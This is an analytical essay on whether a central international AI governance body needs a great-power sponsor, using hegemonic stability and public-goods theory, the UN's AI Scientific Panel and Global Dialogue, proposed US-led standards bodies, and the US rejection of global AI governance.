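# Does a central international AI body need a great-power sponsor?

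## What a central AI body would be, and what a sponsor does

International AI governance consists of the rules, standards, institutions and informal understandings through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. The United Nations, the G7, the Council of Europe, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a series of international summits have produced texts on AI, most of them voluntary. In 2024 a UN advisory body acknowledged "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" but found no comprehensive global framework, as Natorski (2025) recounts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Only a few states participate consistently in the most important of these efforts.

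Some governments and researchers would prefer one central organization with real authority. They disagree about whether such a body can be created without a leading state to call for it, pay for it and submit to it.

There is reason to suspect that a leading state matters, because international organizations are agreements among governments. The political scientist Craig Murphy (2000) argues in *Global governance* that they usually remain "the creatures of the most powerful of their state members". He allows for exceptions. A secretariat can win some independence from its members, much as the managers of a large firm can from its shareholders. But if he is broadly right, the choice of sponsor affects what an AI organization does as well as whether it exists.

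### Four steps of centralization

Centralization means moving authority over AI from many separate bodies and governments into one international organization. It comes in degrees, and a scale of four steps covers most of the range:

1. **A forum for talks.** Governments meet on a schedule and exchange views. They may issue a declaration, which nobody has to act on.
2. **A permanent secretariat.** A standing staff with a budget works between the meetings, gathering data, drafting texts and running programmes.
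3. **Authority to set rules.** The organization adopts standards that its members have promised in advance to follow. If it decides by majority, a state can find itself under a rule that it voted against.
4. **Authority to verify and enforce.** Inspectors check whether states and companies comply, and the organization can make non-compliance costly. For AI this could mean entering data centres or testing a model before its developer releases it.

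Proposals for AI institutions sit all along this scale. Natorski cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 of them by function. Building scientific consensus needs a forum and perhaps a secretariat. Coordinating national regulation moves towards common rules, and enforcing restrictions on AI is at the top of the scale. Joint international research and sharing the benefits of AI, two other functions in the survey, fit the scale badly. A shared laboratory could cost a great deal of money and still have no authority over any government, so a body's cost and its authority have to be considered separately.

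The steps also require members to give up different things. Moving from a forum to a secretariat mostly requires money. Binding rules require each member to give up some freedom to decide for itself, and verification requires access to facilities and trade secrets that governments and companies guard closely. A claim about sponsorship can therefore be true of one step and false of another. For example, the fact that small states can launch a forum is very weak evidence that they can set up inspections.

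The United Nations has already created two institutions near the bottom of the scale, neither of which can bind anyone. In September 2024 its members agreed to create a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments deliberate with companies, academics and civil society groups, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence about the technology. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that set up both, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific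 panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). New co-chairs are now preparing the second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) offers advice on it. Military uses of AI are excluded from the discussion.

### Great powers, frontier AI states and middle powers

A great power is a state with enough military, economic and technological strength to shape or block international arrangements. In AI, the term mainly refers to the United States and China, which are also the two frontier AI states, meaning those whose companies build the most capable models. This overlap matters because a state could in principle have a large army but no significant AI industry, or the reverse.

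*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) helps show how concentrated frontier AI development is. It uses the threshold in a 2025 California law, which treats a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. According to outside estimates, no developer with headquarters in the twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one, had reached that threshold as of 30 July 2026. The closest cases were France, home of Mistral AI, and Canada, home of Cohere. Both companies train and release their own general-purpose models.

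This measure is rough because it relies on estimates where developers do not publish their figures, and because it counts the effort that went into training, which is only loosely tied to how well a model performs. A developer below the threshold could overtake one above it by training more efficiently. Still, Schwab and colleagues also report that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Two governments therefore have direct legal authority over most of the companies whose work an international organization would want to govern.

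Other states with some influence tend to be called "middle powers", a term with no settled definition. Scholars of international relations variously look at a state's material and military strength, its regional influence, its conduct in international institutions and whether its diplomats describe it as a middle power. Writers on AI have often used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that wealth is the wrong test. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the study's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The researchers prefer to define middle powers as states that have no frontier developer at home but have enough of a market, regional following or regulatory record to influence how companies deploy their models.

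Here, a middle power is a state, such as Canada, France, Norway or South Korea, that has real diplomatic, economic or technical weight but does not build the most capable AI models. The choice of definition affects what a coalition of middle powers could do. A coalition of rich democracies would have more money and a closer relationship with Washington. One that included Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria could represent more of the world but would probably find it harder to agree on its aims.

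### What a sponsor does

A sponsor is a state that starts an organization, pays much of its early costs, recruits other members and agrees to follow its rules. Several states can divide these jobs among themselves.

Convening governments takes the fewest resources. It requires diplomats, a venue and enough trust that other governments will attend. Spain and Costa Rica, neither of them a great power, did the equivalent at the UN.

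The next job is paying, which matters most at the start, before an organization has regular dues or a record to justify them. Murphy's earlier book, *International Organization and Industrial Change* (1994), which traces global organizations back to 1850, calls those who summon the conferences sponsors and those who pay benefactors. A sponsor did not have to be a government. In the nineteenth century, the patrons of several conferences on technical and scientific cooperation were members of Europe's old nobility. Murphy's "sponsor" is thus narrower than the usual sense in debates about AI, where people tend to imagine one state doing everything.

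The sponsor's third job is to induce or coerce governments to join. Some will stay away unless they gain by joining or lose by refusing. A sponsor can offer aid, technology or access to its market, and can threaten to withdraw them. Its leverage depends on what it has that others need. In AI, advanced chips and the leading models are obvious candidates.

A sponsor also submits its own companies to the organization's rules. For the most capable models, only a frontier AI state can do this, and no one else can do it on that state's behalf. Schwab and colleagues write that a middle power has to govern models from foreign companies that "it cannot license or tax". It can restrict what those companies sell on its own territory, but it cannot order an inspection of a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

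States have often done some of these jobs and refused others. In Murphy's account of the 1990s, the United States championed an international criminal court and a ban on landmines, then declined to adhere to either agreement. It also failed year after year to pay its UN dues while remaining the organization's most powerful member. Judging American sponsorship by speeches alone, or by signatures alone, would be misleading in all three cases.

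Sponsoring an organization is also different from joining or tolerating it. A member accepts obligations but doesn't have to launch the organization or pay more than its share. A state that merely tolerates the organization stays outside and leaves it alone. A holdout is a state that stays outside even though its participation matters. It may simply tolerate the organization, or it may work against it by pressing others to stay out too. The American attitude to the UN Dialogue moved from tolerance toward opposition within a month. In August 2025 the United States let the resolution through without a vote. In September one of its officials told the Security Council that it rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

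CSIS concluded that this rejection substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, since global governance is difficult without the leading holder of the technology. That judgement is reasonable, but it concerns participation, and the United States could participate while joining late, paying little and letting others lead. A central body may need the great powers as members without needing one of them to found it, yet a good deal of writing on the subject treats the first claim as if it established the second.

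A great-power sponsor could be necessary for a central AI body without being sufficient for its success. If a sponsor is necessary, no such body can exist without one, and a single clear counterexample would refute the claim. Sufficiency means that every body with a sponsor succeeds, so one failure would refute it. But even a long list of sponsored organizations that collapsed wouldn't show whether others could have managed without a sponsor. Sponsorship might also be neither necessary nor sufficient, and simply improve the odds. A state could also be needed to found an organization but not to keep it going.

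### Public goods and free riding

The standard explanation of why states that all want an organization would still need a leader comes from the economics of public goods. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Street lighting is the textbook example. Murphy mentions an international one, the monitoring of infectious diseases. An early warning protects every country it reaches, including those that gave nothing towards the laboratories.

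This invites free riding, which means taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others. Suppose an inspection system for AI costs 100 units a year and is worth 30 to each of ten states. Its total benefit would be 300, well above its cost. But a state that paid for it alone would lose 70, while a state that let the others pay would gain 30. If all ten governments wait for others to pay, the system never starts, even though they all want it.

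If the system is worth 120 to one of the ten states, that state can pay the full cost of 100 and still gain 20, even if the others free-ride. This is the simplest argument for a great-power sponsor. A group of smaller states can also fund the system if their joint gain exceeds the cost. Theorists call the smallest group that can do so a k-group.

A sponsor's money cannot solve every version of the problem. Some shared benefits are weakest-link goods, meaning that the result depends on whoever does least. Protection from a dangerous AI model may be one of these, because ten careful states gain little if an eleventh lets its companies skip the tests. A sponsor can pay the entire bill for such a good and still fail if the eleventh state doesn't make its companies run the tests.

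The term "public good" is also easy to use too broadly. Murphy notes that when the UN's development agency used it for distributive justice, many of the world's privileged would have denied that it applied. AI raises the same doubt. Much of developing countries' enthusiasm for the UN Dialogue concerns access to computing power and skills, which a provider can withhold from states that do not contribute. Free riding is therefore less of a danger, and whoever controls the supply can use it to attract members.

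### Four views of who should lead

Some scholars think a central body would be undesirable whoever sponsors it. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp write that a single organization could gain political weight and avoid duplicated work, but could also turn out slow and brittle.

There are four competing views on sponsorship. The United States government rejects a central body and prefers national control, with partners it chooses. China has sponsored an organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Others think a central body could work only if the United States and China acted together. Still others think a coalition of middle powers can start one without either country.

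## The case that a dominant state must lead, and the theorists who doubt it

Most arguments that a central AI body needs a great power behind it go back to hegemonic stability theory. A hegemon is a state with far more power than any other, and according to the theory, international cooperation depends on having one. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, described it as American political scientists' most prominent approach to post-1945 economic relations between the advanced capitalist countries. Timing helped the theory gain prominence. The United States had dominated the post-war economy, but Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recalls that its dominance looked less secure by the time the academic field began.

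Scholars built the theory to explain stability in trade and money, and whether it also explains how organizations form is a separate question. Even Keohane (1984), whose *After Hegemony* is the best-known reply to the theory, granted that dominant states often play an important part in creating international arrangements, and sometimes a crucial one.

### A state that gains enough to pay alone

The economic argument comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson expected most large groups to fail because of free riding, but he made an exception for a "privileged" group, in which one member gains so much from a shared benefit that it will provide the benefit alone.

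Suppose an international AI agency would cost 100. It is worth 120 to state A, 40 each to states B, C and D, and 5 to each of ten small states. A can pay the full 100 and still gain 20. The other thirteen states gain 170 in total and pay nothing. Haggard and Simmons (1987) point out in *Theories of International Regimes* that the weak then exploit the strong, which reverses the usual picture of power politics.

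The theory's most famous case comes from the economist Charles Kindleberger's *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). In a passage that Eichengreen and DeLong quote in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, he blamed the depth of the slump on the lack of a country willing and able to stabilize the world economy. Such a country had to keep its market open to goods that producers could not sell elsewhere, make long-term loans abroad during downturns, and supply cash in a crisis. Britain had done this until 1913 but no longer had the means, while the United States had the means but did not want the responsibility.

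Power and willingness to lead are therefore separate conditions, and power is a poor guide to willingness. Haggard and Simmons cite a calculation by Jeff Frieden that the American share of world trade was 13.9 per cent in 1929, when the United States refused to lead, and 15.3 per cent in 1960, at the height of its dominance. Trade share is a narrow measure of power, but such a small change can hardly explain such a large difference in conduct. Kindleberger attributed the difference to American domestic politics. By the same reasoning, we cannot infer from the size of the American AI industry whether Washington will sponsor an AI organization.

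Kindleberger preferred strong international institutions to a leading state. In 1973 he listed three good outcomes for the years ahead: the United States could lead again, Europe could take over, or governments could cede some economic sovereignty to international institutions. He found the last the most attractive but perhaps the least likely, and he ended his book by calling the need for institutions "with real authority and sovereignty" pressing. He saw such institutions as a substitute for a leader, so anyone who cites him to show that they require one is adding the premise that somebody powerful has to create them.

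His later work offers some support for that step. In 1933, before a world conference on the depression, Poland, Belgium, Japan, Britain and the International Labour Organization all proposed recovery plans. According to Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, the United States ignored them because they amounted to suggestions that it spend its own money. He took this as a discouraging lesson for small countries, that their good ideas had little value without political weight. But this is only one conference, and the plans depended on American funds. A plan that B, C and D could pay for themselves would not face that obstacle.

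### Leaders who make others pay

Kindleberger's leader is generous, if only because stability is good for its own economy. The political scientist Robert Gilpin described a harsher leader that enforces rules with rewards and punishments and makes smaller states contribute. In the example, A could demand 15 from each of B, C and D and 3 from each small state. That would raise 75, so A would pay only 25 and its net gain would rise from 20 to 95. Every state would still have a net gain, but A would probably need a threat to collect the money, such as closing its market to states that refuse to pay.

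Athens, the classic example, began as the leader of a league based on consent and gradually turned it into an empire. Modern leaders fit the description less well. Haggard and Simmons cite Timothy McKeown's finding that European countries lowered their tariffs in the nineteenth century for their own reasons, with little pressure from Britain. The United States tolerated its allies' departures from free trade for two decades after the Second World War and began to insist on reciprocity only once its relative power had declined.

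A powerful state can also get its way without threatening anyone. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains why states join organizations that leave them worse off than before. When some states go ahead together, they change the choices open to everyone else. Suppose the agency is worth 5 to one of the small states, but its rules would cost that state's companies 10. The state would prefer to have no agency. But if A founds one and foreign buyers start asking for its certificate, staying out might cost the same companies 20 in lost sales. The small state then joins and ends up 5 worse off instead of 15.

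Keohane noticed something similar in American policy of the 1940s. During and just after the war, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and gained more power over Middle Eastern oil. Both measures made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for world trade and money, and some of those who accepted the plans thought them necessary despite their drawbacks. An organization's long list of members is therefore weak evidence that the members wanted it.

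### How well the theory fits the historical record

The evidence for the theory is thin. Stephen Krasner compared the distribution of economic power with the openness of trade over six periods. As Haggard and Simmons summarize his results, the theory predicted trading patterns correctly for 1820–79, 1880–1900 and 1945–60, and failed for 1900–13, 1919–39 and the years after 1960. The monetary version is based on only three cases, which differ in too many other ways to establish much. Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) lists them: the gold standard under British dominance, the unstable years between the wars when no state dominated, and the dollar-based system that lasted until 1971.

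The theory also leaves out military rivalry. Haggard and Simmons argue that the planners who created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were partly trying to unite the capitalist countries against the Soviet bloc. In 1929, without such a rival, the United States had shown little interest in negotiations over an international bank. If that is right, a great power may sponsor an organization because it has an enemy, and may then want to keep that enemy out. That motive would be a problem for an AI body that needs both the United States and China.

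Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, called the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", but they still thought power mattered and built a model to work out how. In the model, the largest state moves first and decides how much effort to demand and from whom. The others then choose whether to contribute. The game repeats indefinitely, so a state that cheats now can lose cooperation later. A very large leader tends to build institutions and assemble a small group whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller leader tends to gather a bigger group that commits to less.

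These results come from a mathematical model and may not describe how governments behave. If they apply to AI, a sponsor of modest size could probably get many governments to attend a conference but would find it harder to set up inspections.

### A small group in place of a leader

Now suppose A comes to value the agency at only 70, perhaps after a change of government. No state will pay the full 100 alone. But B, C and D would together gain 120, so each can pay about 33 and keep about 7. Any two of them would gain only 80, which is less than the cost, so founding the agency without A takes all three. If A is willing to share the cost, two states are enough, because A and any one of the others would together gain 110.

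This is the k-group, which is central to Duncan Snidal's article *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* in *International Organization* (1985). Snidal observed that the theory must assume both that the benefit is a public good and that states cannot act collectively to provide it. If states can act collectively, they don't need a single leader. His models also showed that a leader's decline can improve the outcome for the states as a whole and divide the benefits more fairly.

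If the agency can vary in size, a state that pays alone will stop hiring inspectors when another one is no longer worth the salary to it, however much other states would benefit. A group that shares the cost counts the benefit to all its members, so it will pay for more inspectors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that members of a small group cannot punish outsiders by withdrawing the benefit without hurting themselves. B, C and D could deny A its free 70 only by closing the agency. They may also haggle among themselves. As long as A might take part, each of the three can hope that one of the others will become A's partner and save it the expense. If A has clearly refused, all three know that the agency fails without them, so they are less tempted to hold back.

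Keohane thought that a few governments could cooperate without a dominant state if they deal with one another often and can see who is keeping to the agreement, because a state that breaks its word can then expect the others to retaliate. He pointed to the economic summits of his day, which involved only seven leaders. But *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, which treats the G7 as a "group hegemon", argues that powerful states can lead together only if an institutional arrangement makes collaboration possible. Governments trying to found an institution may not yet have such an arrangement.

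In *Polar Politics* (1993), Oran Young, Gail Osherenko and their collaborators tested more directly whether international agreement requires a dominant power. They compared five efforts to build international arrangements relevant to the Arctic, covering fur seals, the Svalbard archipelago, polar bears, the ozone layer and Arctic haze. They concluded that governments could reach agreement without a dominant power, and that leadership by individuals mattered a great deal.

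Young distinguishes three kinds of leader. A structural leader turns a state's power into bargaining leverage, an entrepreneurial leader brokers deals and frames the issues so that agreement looks possible, and an intellectual leader supplies the ideas. Only structural leadership requires a powerful state. An able diplomat from Costa Rica can be an entrepreneurial leader, and a scientist can be an intellectual one.

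The great powers nonetheless took part in these arrangements. The United States and Russia signed the fur seal treaty of 1911, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the polar bear agreement of 1973. The study is good evidence that an agreement doesn't need one dominant state to impose it, but much weaker evidence that governments can cooperate without the most important states.

### When one absent state spoils the result

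So far, A's absence has deprived the agency only of A's money. That is realistic for some shared benefits. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts these benefits by how countries' contributions combine. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total effort, since a tonne counts the same whoever cuts it. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because any country that still had the disease could infect the rest. The last natural case occurred in Somalia, so the state that matters most for a weakest-link good need not be a powerful one.

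Suppose the agency delivers only 30 per cent of its benefit while A stays outside, because A's companies build many of the models it is meant to restrain. B, C and D now gain 12 each, or 36 together, against a cost of 100. Adding all ten small states raises the total gain to 51, so no coalition without A will found the agency. B, C and D would go ahead only if the agency delivered more than 83 per cent of its benefit without A. For all thirteen states together, the figure is about 59 per cent.

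A pure weakest-link good would deliver nothing without A. The example is closer to what *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls a "weaker-link" good, where the smallest contribution has the most influence but the others still help. The paper also covers "better-shot" goods, where the largest contribution matters most. Disease control and protection against computer viruses are among its examples.

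B, C and D could also afford an agency without A if they settled for a smaller one that cost 30 and still brought them benefits worth 36. A weak agency may be worth having if it is cheap enough, although it would leave most of the original danger in place.

Even when A has to be a member, it does not have to found or sponsor the agency. Suppose the rules would cost A's companies 80, more than the 70 A would gain. A would then refuse to join even if membership were free. But B, C and D could pay A 15 to join, which would leave A 5 ahead. The three would spend 115, including 100 for the agency itself, and gain 120. The bargain fails if A demands more than 20, which is all B, C and D would have left after paying for the agency.

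Some political scientists emphasize agreement among several great powers. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argues that effective global regulation requires such agreement. Without it, governments end up with rival standards or what he calls sham standards, which exist on paper but go largely unenforced. He measures power by market size, so his great powers are the United States and the European Union. By that measure, the EU has a leading role in regulating AI products, even though outside estimates put no European developer at the frontier. Its market gives it less influence over development, because a company can stay out of Europe and still train a dangerous model.

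Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, reached a related conclusion about threats to human survival. According to his dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, states succeed or fail in acting together against such threats mainly because of consensus or rivalry among the great powers. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1942–46, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968–72, and AI since 2014. Agreement becomes possible when leaders see a danger to humanity as a whole, but when they think mainly of their own nation's security, they fear the rival more than the threat itself.

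In a separate paper, Sears counted as a great power any state whose capabilities could threaten humanity's existence, and found three: China, Russia and the United States. The list of states that must agree therefore depends heavily on the definition. His three cases, one of them still unfinished, cannot show what smaller states might have achieved on their own. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, nevertheless proposes a similar remedy for nuclear risk: restoring relations among the great powers. None of this work requires a single leader, and it supports joint sponsorship by rivals more than a body that one rival founds against the other's wishes.

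### Keeping an organization is easier than founding one

Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* to explain why the IMF and the GATT, the world's main trade agreement, had survived the decline of American dominance during the 1970s. He argued that international institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Once they exist, they give governments reliable information about one another, make new agreements easier to reach, and help officials get to know their counterparts. Governments will put up with an institution that none of them would design the same way again, because replacing it would take a lot of effort and might fail.

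Suppose, in the example, that 40 of the agency's 100 goes on setting it up and that 60 is enough to keep it going. If A's valuation falls to 70 after the founding, A will still pay the 60. If A stops paying but remains a member, any two of B, C and D can take over, since together they gain 80, which is enough to maintain the agency but would not have been enough to found it.

Keohane's argument is therefore mostly about maintaining existing institutions. He believed that states could create institutions without a hegemon if they shared important interests and other conditions were favourable. But he warned that this would not be easy, and that the economic institutions of his own time had not necessarily begun that way. He thought the IMF and the GATT had needed active American efforts. He suggested that a sudden crisis could sometimes take the place of a leader, as the oil shock of the 1970s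 had done for the International Energy Agency. In AI, the UN panel and dialogue have the advantage of already existing, but neither has the authority that supporters of a central body want.

The United States also stayed in the IMF and the GATT as its lead shrank, and its departure would have been a harder test. If A leaves an agency that delivers only 30 per cent of its benefit without A, then B, C and D gain 36, which is less than even the upkeep of 60. An organization that limits dangerous AI could probably survive a decline in its founder's power more easily than the founder's exit. Kindleberger was cautious even about decline. In 1988 he hoped the habits of cooperation formed under American leadership would last, but predicted an uncertain path.

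### Which functions of an AI agency need the frontier states

Limits on dangerous development come closest to a weakest-link good, in which the state that contributes least determines how well everyone is protected. A frontier AI state that refuses the limits may also gain a lead over the states that accept them, which gives those states less reason to comply.

Here the example needs a second state like A, because either the United States or China could spoil the result. Suppose the agency delivers only 30 per cent of its benefit unless both take part. If one stays out, the benefit to the other falls from 120 to 36, so it will not pay 100 either. The argument that one dominant state can act alone is therefore weakest for this function, where great powers matter most.

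Even agreement between the two might not be enough for long. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, warns that open-source models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. Users can download and run such models beyond any government's control. Limits would then depend on many more states.

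Shared testing is different, because one good laboratory can help everyone. If a British or South Korean institute discovers that a model can help make a weapon, other governments can use the finding without repeating the work. But an institute can test a model on its own only once it is publicly released. Testing before release requires the developer's consent or an order from the developer's government, so the frontier AI states are again hard to replace for such testing.

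Training for officials and access to computing power are simpler, because a state that stays out reduces the budget but does little other damage. A coalition of middle powers would not need a hegemon to pay on everyone's behalf, since the organization can reserve these benefits for its members. The IMF similarly lends only to member states, and the International Energy Agency shares emergency oil only among its members.

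Reports of AI accidents and misuse fall in between. Each report adds to what everyone knows, and many incidents happen where people use a model, which can be far from where its developer trained it. Middle powers could collect much of this information, but they would miss failures inside the frontier companies unless those companies chose to report them. Without the United States and China, such a scheme might well keep less than the 83 per cent of its value that B, C and D need in the example. But a reporting scheme costs far less to run than an inspectorate, so it could be worthwhile at a much lower figure.

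### Hassabis's proposal for an American standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argues for American leadership in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). He writes that the economic and technical standing of the United States puts it in a good position to take the first step. He wants it to create a standards body for the most capable models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency.

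At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis hopes this American effort would become the starting point for shared international standards.

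Under this proposal, the United States would act first and use access to its market as leverage. Foreign developers would have to meet the American standard to sell to American customers, whether or not their governments had agreed to anything. This resembles Gruber's account, in which states that go ahead change the choices available to everyone else. The main departure from Olson is that industry would supply most of the money, so the leading state would not have to bear the whole cost.

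Washington could impose rules on its own companies. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, Axios reported. No middle power has comparable authority over those models.

It is much less clear how an American body would lead to an international one. Hassabis writes that his framework would "ideally" encourage the international community to reach a consensus, but he doesn't explain why China would accept rules that an American body had written. Until other governments share control of that body, authority over AI remains national. A market-access rule also does little to constrain a developer that sells only at home or gives its model away. This matters especially for the proposed slowdown, since a laboratory outside the agreement could carry on.

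Sears's work suggests a further difficulty with the essay, which appeals to the benefit of all humanity but would have the body work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. *Against Aschenbrenner*, which applies Sears's ideas to an earlier set of essays on AI, argues that treating a common danger as a matter of national security tends to defeat joint action. The Chinese government might see a testing programme that reassures the US government as part of a rival's defences.

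Other heads of AI companies also want the United States to lead, though they disagree about the form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with two others. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can, from its first day, block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an American-led forum that is international from the start, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's plan attracted support quickly, and Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it.

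Hassabis told Axios that he had already briefed the Trump administration and European officials, and that he wanted the body working before the end of the year. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the FINRA model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing the proposal.

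## The United States position: national control and chosen partners

The White House can consider a regulator for American AI companies and still oppose an international one, because it objects to an outside body holding the authority. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control of AI. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, interpreted the speech as a statement that the UN would not dictate American policy.

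Kratsios also made a political argument at the meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He contrasted "bureaucratic management" with the freedom of citizens, cooperation among statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He argued that sweeping regulation encourages centralization, holds back innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". On this view, a body able to inspect every laboratory and stop any model would itself be a dangerous concentration of power. This is the strongest part of the American case, because even people who fear catastrophic AI have reason to worry about such concentrated power.

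Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk", listing it with social equity and climate catastrophism as ideological fixations that obstruct progress. CSIS connects this scepticism to the US refusal. The scepticism matters because, if the large-scale dangers are remote, a central body would take some freedom from its members and protect them from very little.

### From the AI Action Plan to Shenzhen

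President Trump had unveiled the underlying policy two months earlier. AGORA's archived text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union among the bodies that have proposed frameworks for AI. According to the plan, too many of these efforts favour "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or show the influence of Chinese companies on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

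The plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and "reflect American values". It also acknowledges that the most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological and nuclear weapons, but it assigns testing for these dangers to an American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, working with the developers.

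In February 2026, Kratsios addressed developing countries directly at the AI summit in New Delhi. He repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He complained that the UN Dialogue kept up an atmosphere of fear, and argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. In practice, he was offering these countries American technology as a means to what he called real AI sovereignty, which New Kerala's *US Unveils AI Sovereignty Push at India Summit* (2026) quotes him defining as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people".

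Trump most recently stated the US position on 19 November 2026, to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has the same wording. But Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Only the "robust" wording would also rule out strict American law.

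### Votes and withdrawals

American votes at the UN have changed faster than the speeches might suggest. In March 2024 the Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that 120 states had co-sponsored it and all 193 members had joined the consensus. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue unopposed. The United States cast the only vote against another text that day, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that this text concerned cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

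In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN bodies. Few of the 66 dealt with AI, so the US probably rejects international AI governance partly because it is retreating from international organizations in general, and not only because of arguments about AI. New evidence about AI might therefore not be enough to change that position.

The United States broke openly with the UN over AI on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members. It asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that the United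 States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, as quoted in the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Some of the United States' closest partners in AI do not share its view of the UN. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel, and Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined a European Union statement welcoming it.

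### Four premises and their difficulties

The American argument starts from the principle of sovereignty, that governments answerable to their own citizens should decide how to regulate AI. A voter in Ohio can help remove a president but not a UN official. But decisions made in Washington also affect people abroad, who cannot vote in American elections. Sierra Leone's minister told the Council that most AI development takes place in a few countries, and that a global framework was necessary to limit the power of those countries and their companies over everyone else. After the February vote, Spain's delegate said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone.

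A defender of the American view can reply that each country remains free to restrict the AI that its own people use. That works for chatbots or hiring software, but it works poorly for a cyberattack or an engineered disease, which can reach a country that never allowed in the model used to create it. Sovereignty also rules out less than American officials imply, since a government that freely signs a treaty is exercising its sovereignty. The Scientific Panel is advisory and takes no decisions away from anyone, so a critic would have to argue that such bodies tend to acquire authority later.

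A second premise is that international bureaucracies are too slow for a technology that changes within months. The Panel's history partly supports this, since it had no members until almost a year and a half after governments agreed to create it.

Slow preparation can still save time in an emergency. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* warns that the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with AI disasters if they occur. A standing organization would already have contacts and procedures when something went wrong. American officials could answer that a few capable governments can call one another. That would be enough for some incidents, but it would work less well if the model involved had spread to forty countries.

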